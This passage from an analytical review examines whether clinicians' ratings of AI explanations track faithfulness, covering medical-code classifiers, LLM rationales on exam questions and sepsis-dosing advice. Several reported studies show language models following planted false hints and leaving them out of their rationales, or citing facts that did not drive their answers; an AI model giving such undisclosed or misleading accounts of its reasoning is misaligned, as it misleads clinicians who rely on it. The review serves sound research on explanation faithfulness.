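| Aneurysm of other visceral artery | "partial l nephrectomy for renal" | None published | 0.57 |
| Kidney stone | "asthma irritable bowel syndrome gastroparesis osteoporosis" | None published | 0.46 |

The classifier rejected two phrases that the physician had marked as highly informative. It accepted a phrase about kidney surgery as support for an aneurysm, and a list of bowel, lung and bone problems as support for a kidney stone. These few examples are not a random sample, but the classifier's design makes such errors likely. It converts the phrase and the code's description into 200 numbers each, joins them and applies logistic regression. In effect, it scores the phrase and the code separately and adds the two scores, so "large mucus plug" gets the same score whether the code is for a blocked airway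 or a broken ankle. The classifier can learn which phrases tend to be informative in general, but it can't learn whether a phrase fits the code, which is what the physician judged.

### What the substitute inherits

A better classifier could fix that fault, but if it were trained on the same physician's labels, it would still apply his standard to every new phrase. He accepted a mucus plug as good evidence for "foreign body in main bronchus", but a stricter rater might object that mucus from the patient's own lungs isn't a foreign body. The classifier's scores wouldn't show where other clinicians would disagree, even if it scored a million phrases and the averages looked very precise.

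The labels also depend on the original set of phrases. The physician compared four at a time and may have accepted a mediocre phrase because the other three were worse, whereas the classifier scores each phrase alone. The classifier was built to evaluate new methods, but it was trained only on phrases from the four original methods, so its scores may be wrong for a new method whose phrases look different.

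The classifier receives only the phrase and the code's description. It gets no information about the model being explained, so even if it imitated the physician perfectly, it would measure only plausibility. Wood-Doughty and colleagues were right to measure faithfulness separately, and they say future work should collect new labels from people.

*Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) reports a test of another coding model, in which two groups answered the same question sheet about highlighted snippets. Snippets chosen by attention were a more viable choice than those from a version labelled KD, presumably for knowledge distillation, which trains a simple model to copy a complex one. This reverses the 2021 classifier's ranking, although the models were different. In a companion paper, *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim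 and Deng (2022) conclude that using such a system still requires professional coders' expertise, even though it predicts codes more accurately than human coders do.

### Automatic scores for written explanations

Written explanations are longer and more varied than 14-word phrases, and researchers now often score them with language models or other software. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) scored six small language models, three of them specially trained on medical text, for plausibility and faithfulness. The models answered questions from two datasets, QPain (cases about pain treatment) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research).

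No clinician rated these explanations. The plausibility score is the average of two parts:

- Correctness is mainly the similarity between the model's explanation and one written by an expert, adjusted for how many medical terms they share. A larger language model helps to check relevance.
- Consistency is 1 minus the variance in similarity when the researchers repeat or rephrase the question.

Without the adjustment for medical terms, similarity scores can be badly wrong. In one example, a string of nonsense scored 0.88 for similarity to an expert's explanation about rib fractures, and the adjustment reduced the score to 0.

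Consistency makes up half of the plausibility score but adds little information, because it was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be equally good or "equally flawed" in this respect. A model that repeated the same useless explanation every time would get the maximum score for consistency and at least 0.5 for plausibility.

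The paper describes three measures of faithfulness: whether the explanation can answer questions based on it, whether the model changes its answer when given an argument for the opposite one, and whether the model reports that information is missing after important words are deleted. In 11 of 12 cases, the published faithfulness score matches the average of the last two measures, so the first seems to have been left out.

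| Model | QPain: plausibility | QPain: faithfulness | PubMedQA: plausibility | PubMedQA: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral (medical) | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Meditron (medical) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| MMed-Llama3 (medical) | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

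Gemma had the highest plausibility score on both datasets, but its faithfulness was 0.65 on one and 0.23 on the other. Across the six models, the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness was 0.37 on QPain and 0.79 on PubMedQA. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so these results are compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

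*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) did find that, among six models from the Gemma-2 family, those with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. GPT-4o judged how plausible the explanations were. The researchers measured faithfulness by activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to find out which signals affect the output. They counted an explanation as more faithful if the signals behind it resembled those behind the answer.

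The study used 100 samples per task, which Yeo and colleagues warn is a limited number, and none of the tasks was medical. GPT-4o may also miss a wrong drug dose that a doctor would notice, and training models to get high ratings from GPT-4o would carry the same risk as training them on clinicians' votes.

### Correlation across models and within one model

Even if doctors had supplied the ratings, a doctor could not use a correlation across models to decide which of one model's explanations to believe. In the invented example below, three models each produce four explanations. Each cell shows a plausibility score from 1 to 5, then a faithfulness score from 0 to 100.

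| Model | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 1, 30 | 3, 10 | 3, 30 | 2, 20 |
| B | 2, 40 | 2, 60 | 4, 40 | 4, 60 | 3, 50 |
| C | 3, 70 | 3, 90 | 5, 70 | 5, 90 | 4, 80 |

Across the models, average faithfulness rises with average plausibility, from 20 at a plausibility of 2 to 80 at a plausibility of 4, and the correlation is 1. Within each model, plausibility and faithfulness are uncorrelated. Model B's explanations, for example, have an average faithfulness of 50 whether they score 2 or 4 for plausibility. A hospital that chose the model with the highest average plausibility would therefore get the most faithful one, C, but a doctor using C would gain nothing by trusting its more plausible explanations over its less plausible ones.

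This pattern could easily occur in practice. A more capable model might write better and describe its reasons more accurately, which would raise both averages. The differences among that model's explanations might come from something else, such as how familiar the topic is or how confident the wording sounds.

Pooling the data can hide the problem. If a researcher combined all 12 explanations regardless of model, the correlation would be 0.59, entirely because of differences between the models. The brain tumour study avoided this by comparing heatmap methods for the same model.

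To test whether plausibility is a useful guide to individual explanations, researchers need both scores for many explanations from the same model. With 100 explanations, a correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to stand out from chance.

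## Written explanations of medical exam answers: expert opinion against causal tests

Exam questions are convenient for testing whether a language model's rationale is faithful because the answer is a single letter. Researchers can edit the question, run the model again and see at once whether the answer has changed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also asked physicians to rate text from the same models.

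### One question, two tests

Their example question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light-coloured skin and silver hair. Under the microscope, some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. All five options are immune disorders, and the correct one is A, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease that affects both pigment and white blood cells.

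The model must give its reasoning in at most five steps, and each step must quote the words in the question that it relies on. For this question, the rationale cited three facts: the infections, the skin and hair, and the bubbles. The fact-removal test then works like this:

1. Record the model's answer to the full question.
2. Replace the first quoted phrase, "recurrent bacterial infections", with the word "REDACTED" and ask again.
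3. Restore that phrase and do the same with each of the others.
4. Calculate the share of cited facts whose removal changed the answer.

If the answer changed only when the bubbles were missing, the score would be one out of three, and the other two facts would seem not to have affected the answer. Afolabi and colleagues call this removing a reasoning step, but they edit only the question, and the model writes a new rationale each time. The test therefore shows whether the answer depends on a fact, but not whether the rationale's sentence about that fact affected the answer.

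The hint test adds a line to the same question saying that the correct answer is B, leukocyte adhesion deficiency, in which white blood cells can't leave the bloodstream properly. Suppose the model switches from A to B and writes that recurrent infections suggest faulty white blood cells. This rationale is unfaithful because the hint changed the answer and the rationale doesn't mention it. If the model had ignored the hint and answered A, leaving the hint out of the rationale would not have been unfaithful.

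The removal test can detect facts that a rationale cites but that weren't needed for the model's answer, while the hint test can detect an influence that the rationale leaves out.

### Hints that the rationale leaves out

Afolabi and colleagues used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
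| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

Faithfulness here depends on whether the rationale discloses that the model followed the hint, not on whether the model followed it, since a model trained to follow instructions might well take the user's word. Claude followed the hint in 41 of the 51 cases where it acknowledged the hint and in 39 of the other 49, so acknowledging it didn't make Claude any more accurate. But a doctor who read those 41 rationales could at least have discounted the answers.

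Correct hints would be harder for a doctor to notice than wrong ones. They changed between 9 and 14 of each model's 100 answers, and the researchers found no rationale that acknowledged one. If a wrong hint leads the model to leukocyte adhesion deficiency, a paediatrician may object that the diagnosis doesn't explain the silver hair. But the rationale can be medically perfect when a correct hint leads the model to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, and she then has good reason to give it a 5.

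The true rates of acknowledgement may be somewhat higher. The researchers used software that searched for phrases such as "the hint suggests". Every phrase on its list contained a form of the word "hint", so it would have missed "since B is stated to be correct". Spot checks by people agreed with the software, but Afolabi and colleagues still describe the rates as lower bounds.

Not every irrelevant cue has this effect. In another test, the researchers showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the next question was a different letter, the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, so the pattern had hardly any influence to disclose in a rationale.

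A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, followed false hints less often in a much larger study, but it too usually failed to mention them in its answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested it and two open models on 8,627 questions. They added one false sentence to each question, either asserting a wrong answer or giving made-up medical evidence for it. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested answer in 49% of cases after a bare assertion and in 21% after false evidence. Assertions attributed to an authority raised the share of suggested answers by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for those attributed to the patient.

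The researchers checked whether the model's answers to 1,153 of the questions mentioned the false sentence. GPT-5.4 left out the assertion in 87% of its answers and the false evidence in 52%. It had followed the assertion in 61% of the answers that didn't mention it, but the false evidence in only 2% of the answers that left it out, so it had usually ignored evidence it didn't mention.

Many models also produce a reasoning trace, a longer working text that comes before the visible answer. One of the open models, gpt-oss-120b, omitted the false sentence from only 2% to 6% of its traces but omitted the assertion from 93% of its visible answers. Companies that run the leading models withhold the full trace, so clinicians who rate these models' explanations are reading the text that is more likely to omit the influence.

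### Cited facts that make no difference

In the removal test by Afolabi and colleagues, removing a cited fact changed the answer 10% of the time for ChatGPT, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini. They interpret this as a sign that many rationales justify an answer the model had already reached.

They also say that removing facts improved the models' answers more often than it harmed them, but their own figures show the opposite. ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removing a fact spoiled 5% of the correct answers and fixed 31% of the wrong ones, which is a loss of about 4.6 answers and a gain of about 2.5. The 31% looks impressive only because it applies to eight questions. Accuracy fell for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. (The text of the paper gives Claude's fall as one point, but the tables support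 eight.)

The main objection to the 10% figure is that medical cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the example question, the sentence after the redacted phrase says that the boy has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections", so the redaction removes almost no information. Even removing the clue completely might not matter, because his skin, his hair and the bubbles also suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Two models could both cite the hair and the bubbles even if one used both facts and the other had memorised the question from its training data.

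| Removed from the question | Model that uses both facts | Model that memorised the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | A | A |
| Bubbles | A | A |
| Both | No longer A | A |

Both models score zero out of two when the researchers remove one fact at a time, although one rationale is faithful and the other is not. The researchers can tell the two apart only by removing both facts together. Jiang and colleagues raise this problem in their review, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes it as a limit of its own step-removal test.

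Low scores also occur outside medicine. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that at most 8.9% of reasoning steps in mathematics problems were critical when researchers removed them one at a time. The two percentages are only loosely comparable because that test removed steps from the model's reasoning rather than facts from the question.

Afolabi and colleagues reply that their result is a lower bound on causal influence, and that future studies should remove several steps together. That fairly answers the point about redundancy, but 10% could also be too high. Some answers would probably have changed between runs even without redaction, and the researchers don't report how often. The word "REDACTED" could also confuse a model. The researchers cite earlier work in which redaction behaved much like other ways of hiding text, but concede that they can't rule out such confusion.

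### Which clinical concepts matter

Chance changes of answer are a bigger problem for Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They tested six models on 150 MedQA questions and measured three things:

- **Stability of the explanation:** how similar the reasoning is when the model answers the same question ten times.
- **Causal faithfulness:** the share of cited clinical concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer.
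- **Stability under rewording:** how often the answer stays the same when another model rewrites the question without changing its clinical details.

The main result is that only 23.3% of cited concepts were causally necessary, although the six models' published scores average 25%. The rewording test roughly checks how much of this could be due to chance.

| Model | Removing a cited concept changed the answer | Rewording the question changed the answer |
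|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, removing a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison isn't exact, because some rewordings may have accidentally altered a detail. But it suggests that a good part of the 23.3% reflects unstable answers. The share of concepts that truly drove the answer may therefore be even lower than Bolla and colleagues report, leaving aside concepts whose influence the test missed because other details in the question gave the same information.

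Removing a concept changed the answer in 40% of cases when the original answer was wrong, but in only 21% when it was right. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. A simpler explanation is that a model's answers are unstable on hard questions, so almost any edit can change them. In line with this, the faithfulness score was lower when a model answered more consistently across repeated runs (a correlation of −0.47). Easy questions may also contain more redundant clues, so removing one is less likely to change the answer.

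The results by type of concept were:

| Type of concept | Removal changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | 31.8% |
| Treatment | 31.1% |
| Diagnostic | 26.1% |
| Pathology | 21.2% |
| Symptom | 19.2% |

Bolla and colleagues advise doctors to be cautious about explanations based on symptoms, but the evidence for this is thin. The symptom figure is based on 156 of the roughly 4,500 concepts that the models cited, and the anatomy figure on 170. Case descriptions are also likely to repeat symptoms or support them with other findings, which would lower the symptoms' score even if the model used them.

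The paper's worked example raises another doubt about the causal test. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini correctly predicts a low level of parathyroid hormone. Its explanation cites DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, among other concepts, and the researchers count both as causal because removing them changed the answer. But neither term appears in the case as printed; the model inferred both from it. Either the researchers deleted nothing and the answer changed by chance, or they deleted other text and the score reflects the effect of that text.

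### Measuring the size of an effect

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with chance by running each version of a question 50 times. They used 30 MedQA questions about patients. A language model listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question without each concept in turn. The researchers then compared two numbers for every concept:

- Its causal effect is how much the distribution of answers shifts when the concept is missing, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. No shift gives 0. If the model chose A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, and removing the concept changed this to 60% and 40%, the effect would be 0.31. A test that looked only at the most common answer would record no change.
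- Its implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the size of each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals were wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the scores are weak evidence for ranking these models, which are now old.

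One question is about a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and hospital meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment. The table shows three of the concepts for Claude.

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
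| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The explanations never mentioned the concept with the largest effect. A doctor would probably not notice the omission, because a patient's vital signs and her refusal of treatment are sensible things to mention. Claude's faithfulness score for this question was −0.27 (interval −0.75 to 0.22), so even 50 runs of each version leave a lot of uncertainty about a single explanation.

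Matton and colleagues still removed one concept at a time. They acknowledge that this can fail when concepts are correlated and suggest changing several at once. The model that rewrote the questions also made some errors.

Some unfaithful rationales are easier to catch by reading. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, the rationale from Llama 3.1 still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug. A doctor who carefully compared the rationale with the edited question could see the mistake without a causal test.

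Across the 11 models with rationales available to examine, an average of 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the rationale nor changed the answer. This figure overstates the problem, because a rationale can reasonably omit a detail that doesn't matter. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Meditron had the lowest rate of missed edits, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly, so its apparent sensitivity to clinical detail may mostly reflect erratic answering.

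### What the physicians rated

For their human study, Afolabi and colleagues instead took 30 questions that members of the public posted on the internet forum r/AskDocs and asked each of the three models to reply. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 replies without knowing which model had written them. The physicians used five scales, each from 1 to 5.

| Physicians' average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
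|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |

The physicians also flagged invented facts and "silent error corrections", meaning places where a text seems to fix an earlier mistake with no mention of the change. They used these flags only nine times in 450 ratings.

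Laypeople rated how easy the replies were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. Average trustworthiness ratings differed little, at 3.98 for ChatGPT, 3.91 for Claude and 3.83 for Gemini. Laypeople found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, although physicians rated them the least accurate. The ChatGPT replies that physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand (a correlation of −0.37). Of the 45 correlations of this kind that the researchers calculated, eight were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance.

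According to the appendix, the intraclass correlation was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople. Afolabi and colleagues call this moderate, but these figures are for the reliability of each panel's average score. The reliability of a single rater's score works out to only about 0.16 for physicians and 0.09 for laypeople.

The paper's introduction misleadingly calls the physicians' scores "clinician-rated faithfulness metrics". All five scales, even logical consistency, and the reasoning rubrics measure properties of the text, not what caused the model to write it. The replies also contained little explanation to judge, because the researchers had asked the models to be concise and leave out unnecessary details.

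The physicians never saw the exam rationales, and the researchers ran no causal tests on the forum replies, so the study can't show whether higher-rated explanations were more faithful. Only the three models' averages can be compared. Logical consistency was nearly the same for all three, while the rate at which they acknowledged wrong hints ranged from 0% to 51%. ChatGPT had the best ratings on every scale and never acknowledged a hint. This fits the idea that ratings don't detect unfaithfulness, but three models with different questions in each test are far too little evidence for a correlation. The machine-judged comparisons of plausibility and faithfulness had the same weakness, with only six models.

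### A direct test of ratings against faithfulness

None of these studies asked clinicians to rate the same rationales that it tested causally. A study that did both could give one model 200 patient cases written for the study, so that the model couldn't have memorised them. The model would answer each case once, with a rationale that cites five facts, and the researchers would use that exact text for both the clinicians' ratings and the causal tests.

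In the clinical part, physicians would rate how convincing each rationale is and predict whether the model's answer would change without each cited fact. The researchers can check these predictions. Five physicians as reliable as those in the forum study would not be enough for precise ratings. If the true correlation between plausibility and faithfulness were 0.40, noise in their average ratings alone would lower the measured correlation to about 0.28. Raising the panel's reliability from 0.49 to 0.80 would take about 21 physicians, or a clearer rubric.

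In the causal part, the researchers would make 18 versions of each case: one unedited, one reworded, five with a single cited fact removed, ten with a pair removed, and one with all five removed. They would run each version 50 times. The unedited and reworded versions would show how much the answers vary anyway, and removing pairs would reveal many of the redundant facts. The researchers would also need to remove some important facts that the rationale does not cite, since an explanation can be unfaithful by omission.

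The analysis should treat correct and wrong answers separately. Doctors would probably rate rationales for correct answers higher, but in the study by Bolla and colleagues, correct answers had lower faithfulness scores. If both patterns held, pooling all the answers could create a misleading negative correlation between ratings and faithfulness, much as pooling different models can create a positive one.

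The researchers could also make a sharper comparison by planting hints in some additional cases. For each case, they would find two rationales that reach the same answer, one written with the hint and one without it. They would keep only cases in which the model usually gives a different answer without the hint. Doctors would rate both rationales without seeing the hint. If they gave the same scores to rationales that concealed the hint as to those written without one, the ratings could not be used to detect this kind of unfaithfulness, however well the doctors agreed with one another.

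This study would be large but possible. At two minutes per rationale, 21 physicians would need 140 hours in total for the 200 main cases. The 18 versions would require 180,000 model runs, about half as many as Xu and colleagues carried out.

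## Sepsis dosing: usefulness ratings against prescriptions and gaze

Ratings that reveal nothing about a model could still be worth collecting if they predicted what doctors do with its advice. A group at Imperial College London tested this twice on sepsis treatment. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection causes inflammation and damages organs. Intensive care doctors support circulation with fluid through a drip and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal.

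These treatments clearly affect survival on average, but sepsis is too complex for anyone to tell what a given dose did for a particular patient (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*). Nobody therefore knows the best doses for each patient, and doctors treat similar patients very differently.

The AI Clinician is a model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, divided into four-hour blocks. The model assigns each block to one of 750 patient states. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations should reduce deaths the most, based on these records. Its recommendations often differ from what doctors at the bedside think is best, and it is hard to say who is right because there is no correct dose to check against.

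### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer and chose a dose of both drugs for the next hour. The first four cases were practice. The other 12 came from a pool of 24 patients and fell into four conditions:

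- Baseline: the patient's data only
- Peers: the data and a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- AI: the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- AI with explanation: the data, the recommended doses and a list of the five patient variables ranked as most important

Every doctor experienced all four conditions, but with different patients. The researchers could then compare the doses that different doctors gave the same patient.

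| Extra information | Fluid: average difference from baseline (ml/h) | p | Vasopressor: average difference from baseline (mcg/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's recommendation changed the doctors' prescriptions, but the explanation made almost no further difference. Doctors spent 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 seconds without it, so most of them probably didn't study it for long.

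The differences in the table ignore direction, so 50 ml/h more and 50 ml/h less both count as 50. Two groups of doctors with identical information would also differ by chance, so the AI did not cause the whole 90 ml/h difference. In the peer condition, the average difference was 70 ml/h, but the effect was not statistically significant.

The explanation itself was weak. The software ranked each variable by how close the patient's value was to the average for the patient's state. At best, this explains why the model chose that state, but not why it recommends a particular dose for it. The method can also rank the wrong variables first. If the average temperature were 37 °C in every state and the patient's temperature were 37 °C, temperature would top the list even though it could not have affected which state the model chose. Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem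 physiologically plausible, and those who gave the explanation a low rating may well have been right.

### Ratings and closeness to the AI's dose

After the last case, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.22 among trainees and 1.97 among senior doctors, or about 2.1 overall. They gave higher ratings (2.98 and 2.39) to the idea of showing peers' doses and the AI's doses together, which the experiment had not tried.

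Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between doctors' usefulness ratings and how close their doses were to the AI's when they had an explanation. They concluded that self-reports may not be a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

One problem with this inference is that each doctor gave a single rating for all the explanations she had seen. If one explanation had been very helpful and the others useless, she might have answered 2, and the researchers would not know which prescription to compare with her answer.

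An explanation can also be useful without bringing a doctor's prescription closer to the AI's dose. If the list of variables shows her that the model gave too much weight to an unreliable blood test, she might reject the advice and give the explanation a 5. Another doctor might give it a 5 because it convinced her to accept the advice. With enough doctors of both kinds, ratings would be unrelated to how close the prescriptions were to the AI's dose, even if all the doctors reported their experience accurately.

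Closeness to the AI's dose is also a poor measure of the AI's influence, because a doctor may have intended to prescribe that dose anyway.

### The influence of advice

To measure influence, researchers need to know what the doctor would have prescribed without the advice. In their later eye-tracking experiment, the Imperial researchers asked for a dose before and after the advice and used this formula:

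influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advice − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml/h of fluid, the AI recommends 300, and she settles on 150. Her influence score is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A score of 0 means she kept her planned dose, 1 means she adopted the AI's dose, and a negative score means she moved away from it.

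Influence and closeness can rank doctors in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial dose (ml/h) | 100 | 290 |
| AI's recommended dose | 300 | 300 |
| Final dose | 200 | 290 |
| Influence | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance from the AI's dose | 100 | 10 |

Doctor B's final dose is much closer to the AI's, but the AI changed only doctor A's prescription. In the experiment with 86 doctors, each doctor prescribed only once per patient, so the researchers could not calculate the AI's influence on individual prescriptions and had to use each dose's distance from the AI's instead.

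The formula can give a high score for a small change when the initial dose is close to the recommended dose. A doctor who goes from 290 to 310 ml/h after a recommendation of 300 gets a score of 2. If her initial dose is exactly 300, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to leave the case out.

More importantly, influence doesn't measure whether the patient benefits. Nobody can say whether doctor A's patient is better off with 200 ml/h than with 100, and if the advice is dangerous, the best influence score is 0 or below. Even a perfect correlation between ratings and influence would show only that doctors follow the AI more when they like its explanations, which could be automation bias.

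Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using the AI Clinician. Explanations increased perceived usefulness and made clinicians more confident in their own decisions, but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout and others always accepted some part of it. Many "negotiated", following one aspect of a recommendation and rejecting, adjusting or delaying another. Counting agreements would miss much of an explanation's effect in such cases, for example when a doctor accepts the fluid dose because of the explanation but waits an hour before starting the vasopressor.

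### Eye tracking in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) moved the task to a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. Nineteen intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctors prescribed both drugs, saw the AI's advice on a large screen, and then confirmed or changed their doses.

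The researchers had made up the advice. It was safe for four of the patients and unsafe for the other two, meaning that it recommended an extreme overdose or underdose. Four explanations appeared around it at the same time:

- a description of how much better the AI expected its recommendation to be than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose
- the five most important patient variables
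- the three most influential examples from the training data

The doctors disagreed widely in their initial prescriptions. On average, a doctor's fluid dose was 217 ml/h above or below the group's average for the same patient.

Glasses with cameras recorded where the doctors looked. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Each explanation received about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that was not statistically significant.

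Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation, which seems too strong. If 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30%. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference for the explanations.

Doctors would also have had difficulty identifying unsafe advice from the explanations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They still seem to have recognised the dangerous vasopressor doses. Their final doses differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 mcg/kg/min, compared with 0.04 for the safe advice.

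Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 0 to 4. The average rating was 3.2 for the explanations overall but 1.4 for the training examples. For each of the four types of explanation, the researchers found no correlation between doctors' ratings and the number of times they had looked at it.

An average of 3.2 on this scale is equivalent to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, twice the average in the earlier experiment. Both experiments involved intensive care doctors and sepsis, and included a list of five important variables. The realistic setting and the three additional explanations may have raised the ratings, but we can't tell from the data which mattered. A hospital that saw only one of these averages could easily misjudge whether intensive care doctors find explanations useful.

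### Why gaze is not use

Doctors rated the training examples lowest of the four types of explanation but looked at them the most relative to their size on the screen, 6.1 times as much as chance would predict. The figure for the list of important variables was 3.3. Doctors may look longest at what they find confusing as well as at what they find useful. The training examples were also mostly text, whereas the important variables appeared in a chart, which takes less time to read.

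Gaze data show where a doctor looked, but not whether what she saw helped her. She might understand a chart at a glance and change her prescription because of it, or read three training examples twice and decide they are irrelevant. A lack of correlation between gaze and ratings therefore doesn't show which was the worse guide to what helped her.

Doctors blinked about 24 times a minute when they looked at the AI's advice and explanations, and 12 times a minute when they looked at the patient, monitor and chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have paid closer attention to the ordinary clinical information. But blink rate also had no clear relationship with the AI's influence on their doses.

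### How large a correlation could go unnoticed

With few participants, a real correlation can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The smallest correlation that is significant at the usual 5% level is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of people and t is a cut-off from a standard table, close to 2 for these samples. The table shows the result if each doctor counts once.

| | Dosing experiment | Eye-tracking experiment |
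|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86 | 19 |
| Smallest significant correlation | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| True correlation that the study would detect 80% of the time | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The eye-tracking experiment is very weak evidence that ratings and gaze are unrelated, because it included only 19 doctors. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in four. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with true values between about −0.45 and 0.45.

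The dosing experiment is more informative, but its article gives no coefficient for the usefulness ratings, only a graph and the statement that there was no correlation. A similar analysis in the article may have counted repeated cases from the same doctor as independent. It correlated doctors' general attitude to AI with how far their fluid doses were from the AI's, and the article gives r = −0.078 and p = 0.075. With 86 independent people, the p-value would be about 0.48. The published value fits about 516 observations, which would be six AI-assisted cases for each of the 86 doctors.

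If the researchers analysed the usefulness ratings in the same way, they counted each doctor's single rating several times, which would make the result look more precise than it is. Three prescriptions by one doctor don't show how doctors with different opinions behave. The data are public, so another researcher could repeat the analysis with one average per doctor.

Those averages would still be noisy, because each doctor probably saw only three patients with an explanation. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7 and the averages 0.4, a true correlation of 0.40 would shrink to about 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.4) = 0.21, right at the threshold for 86 people. I think the dosing experiment is reasonable evidence against a strong link between usefulness ratings and closeness to the AI's dose, but it could have missed a moderate one.

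### Health workers and the risk of a heart attack

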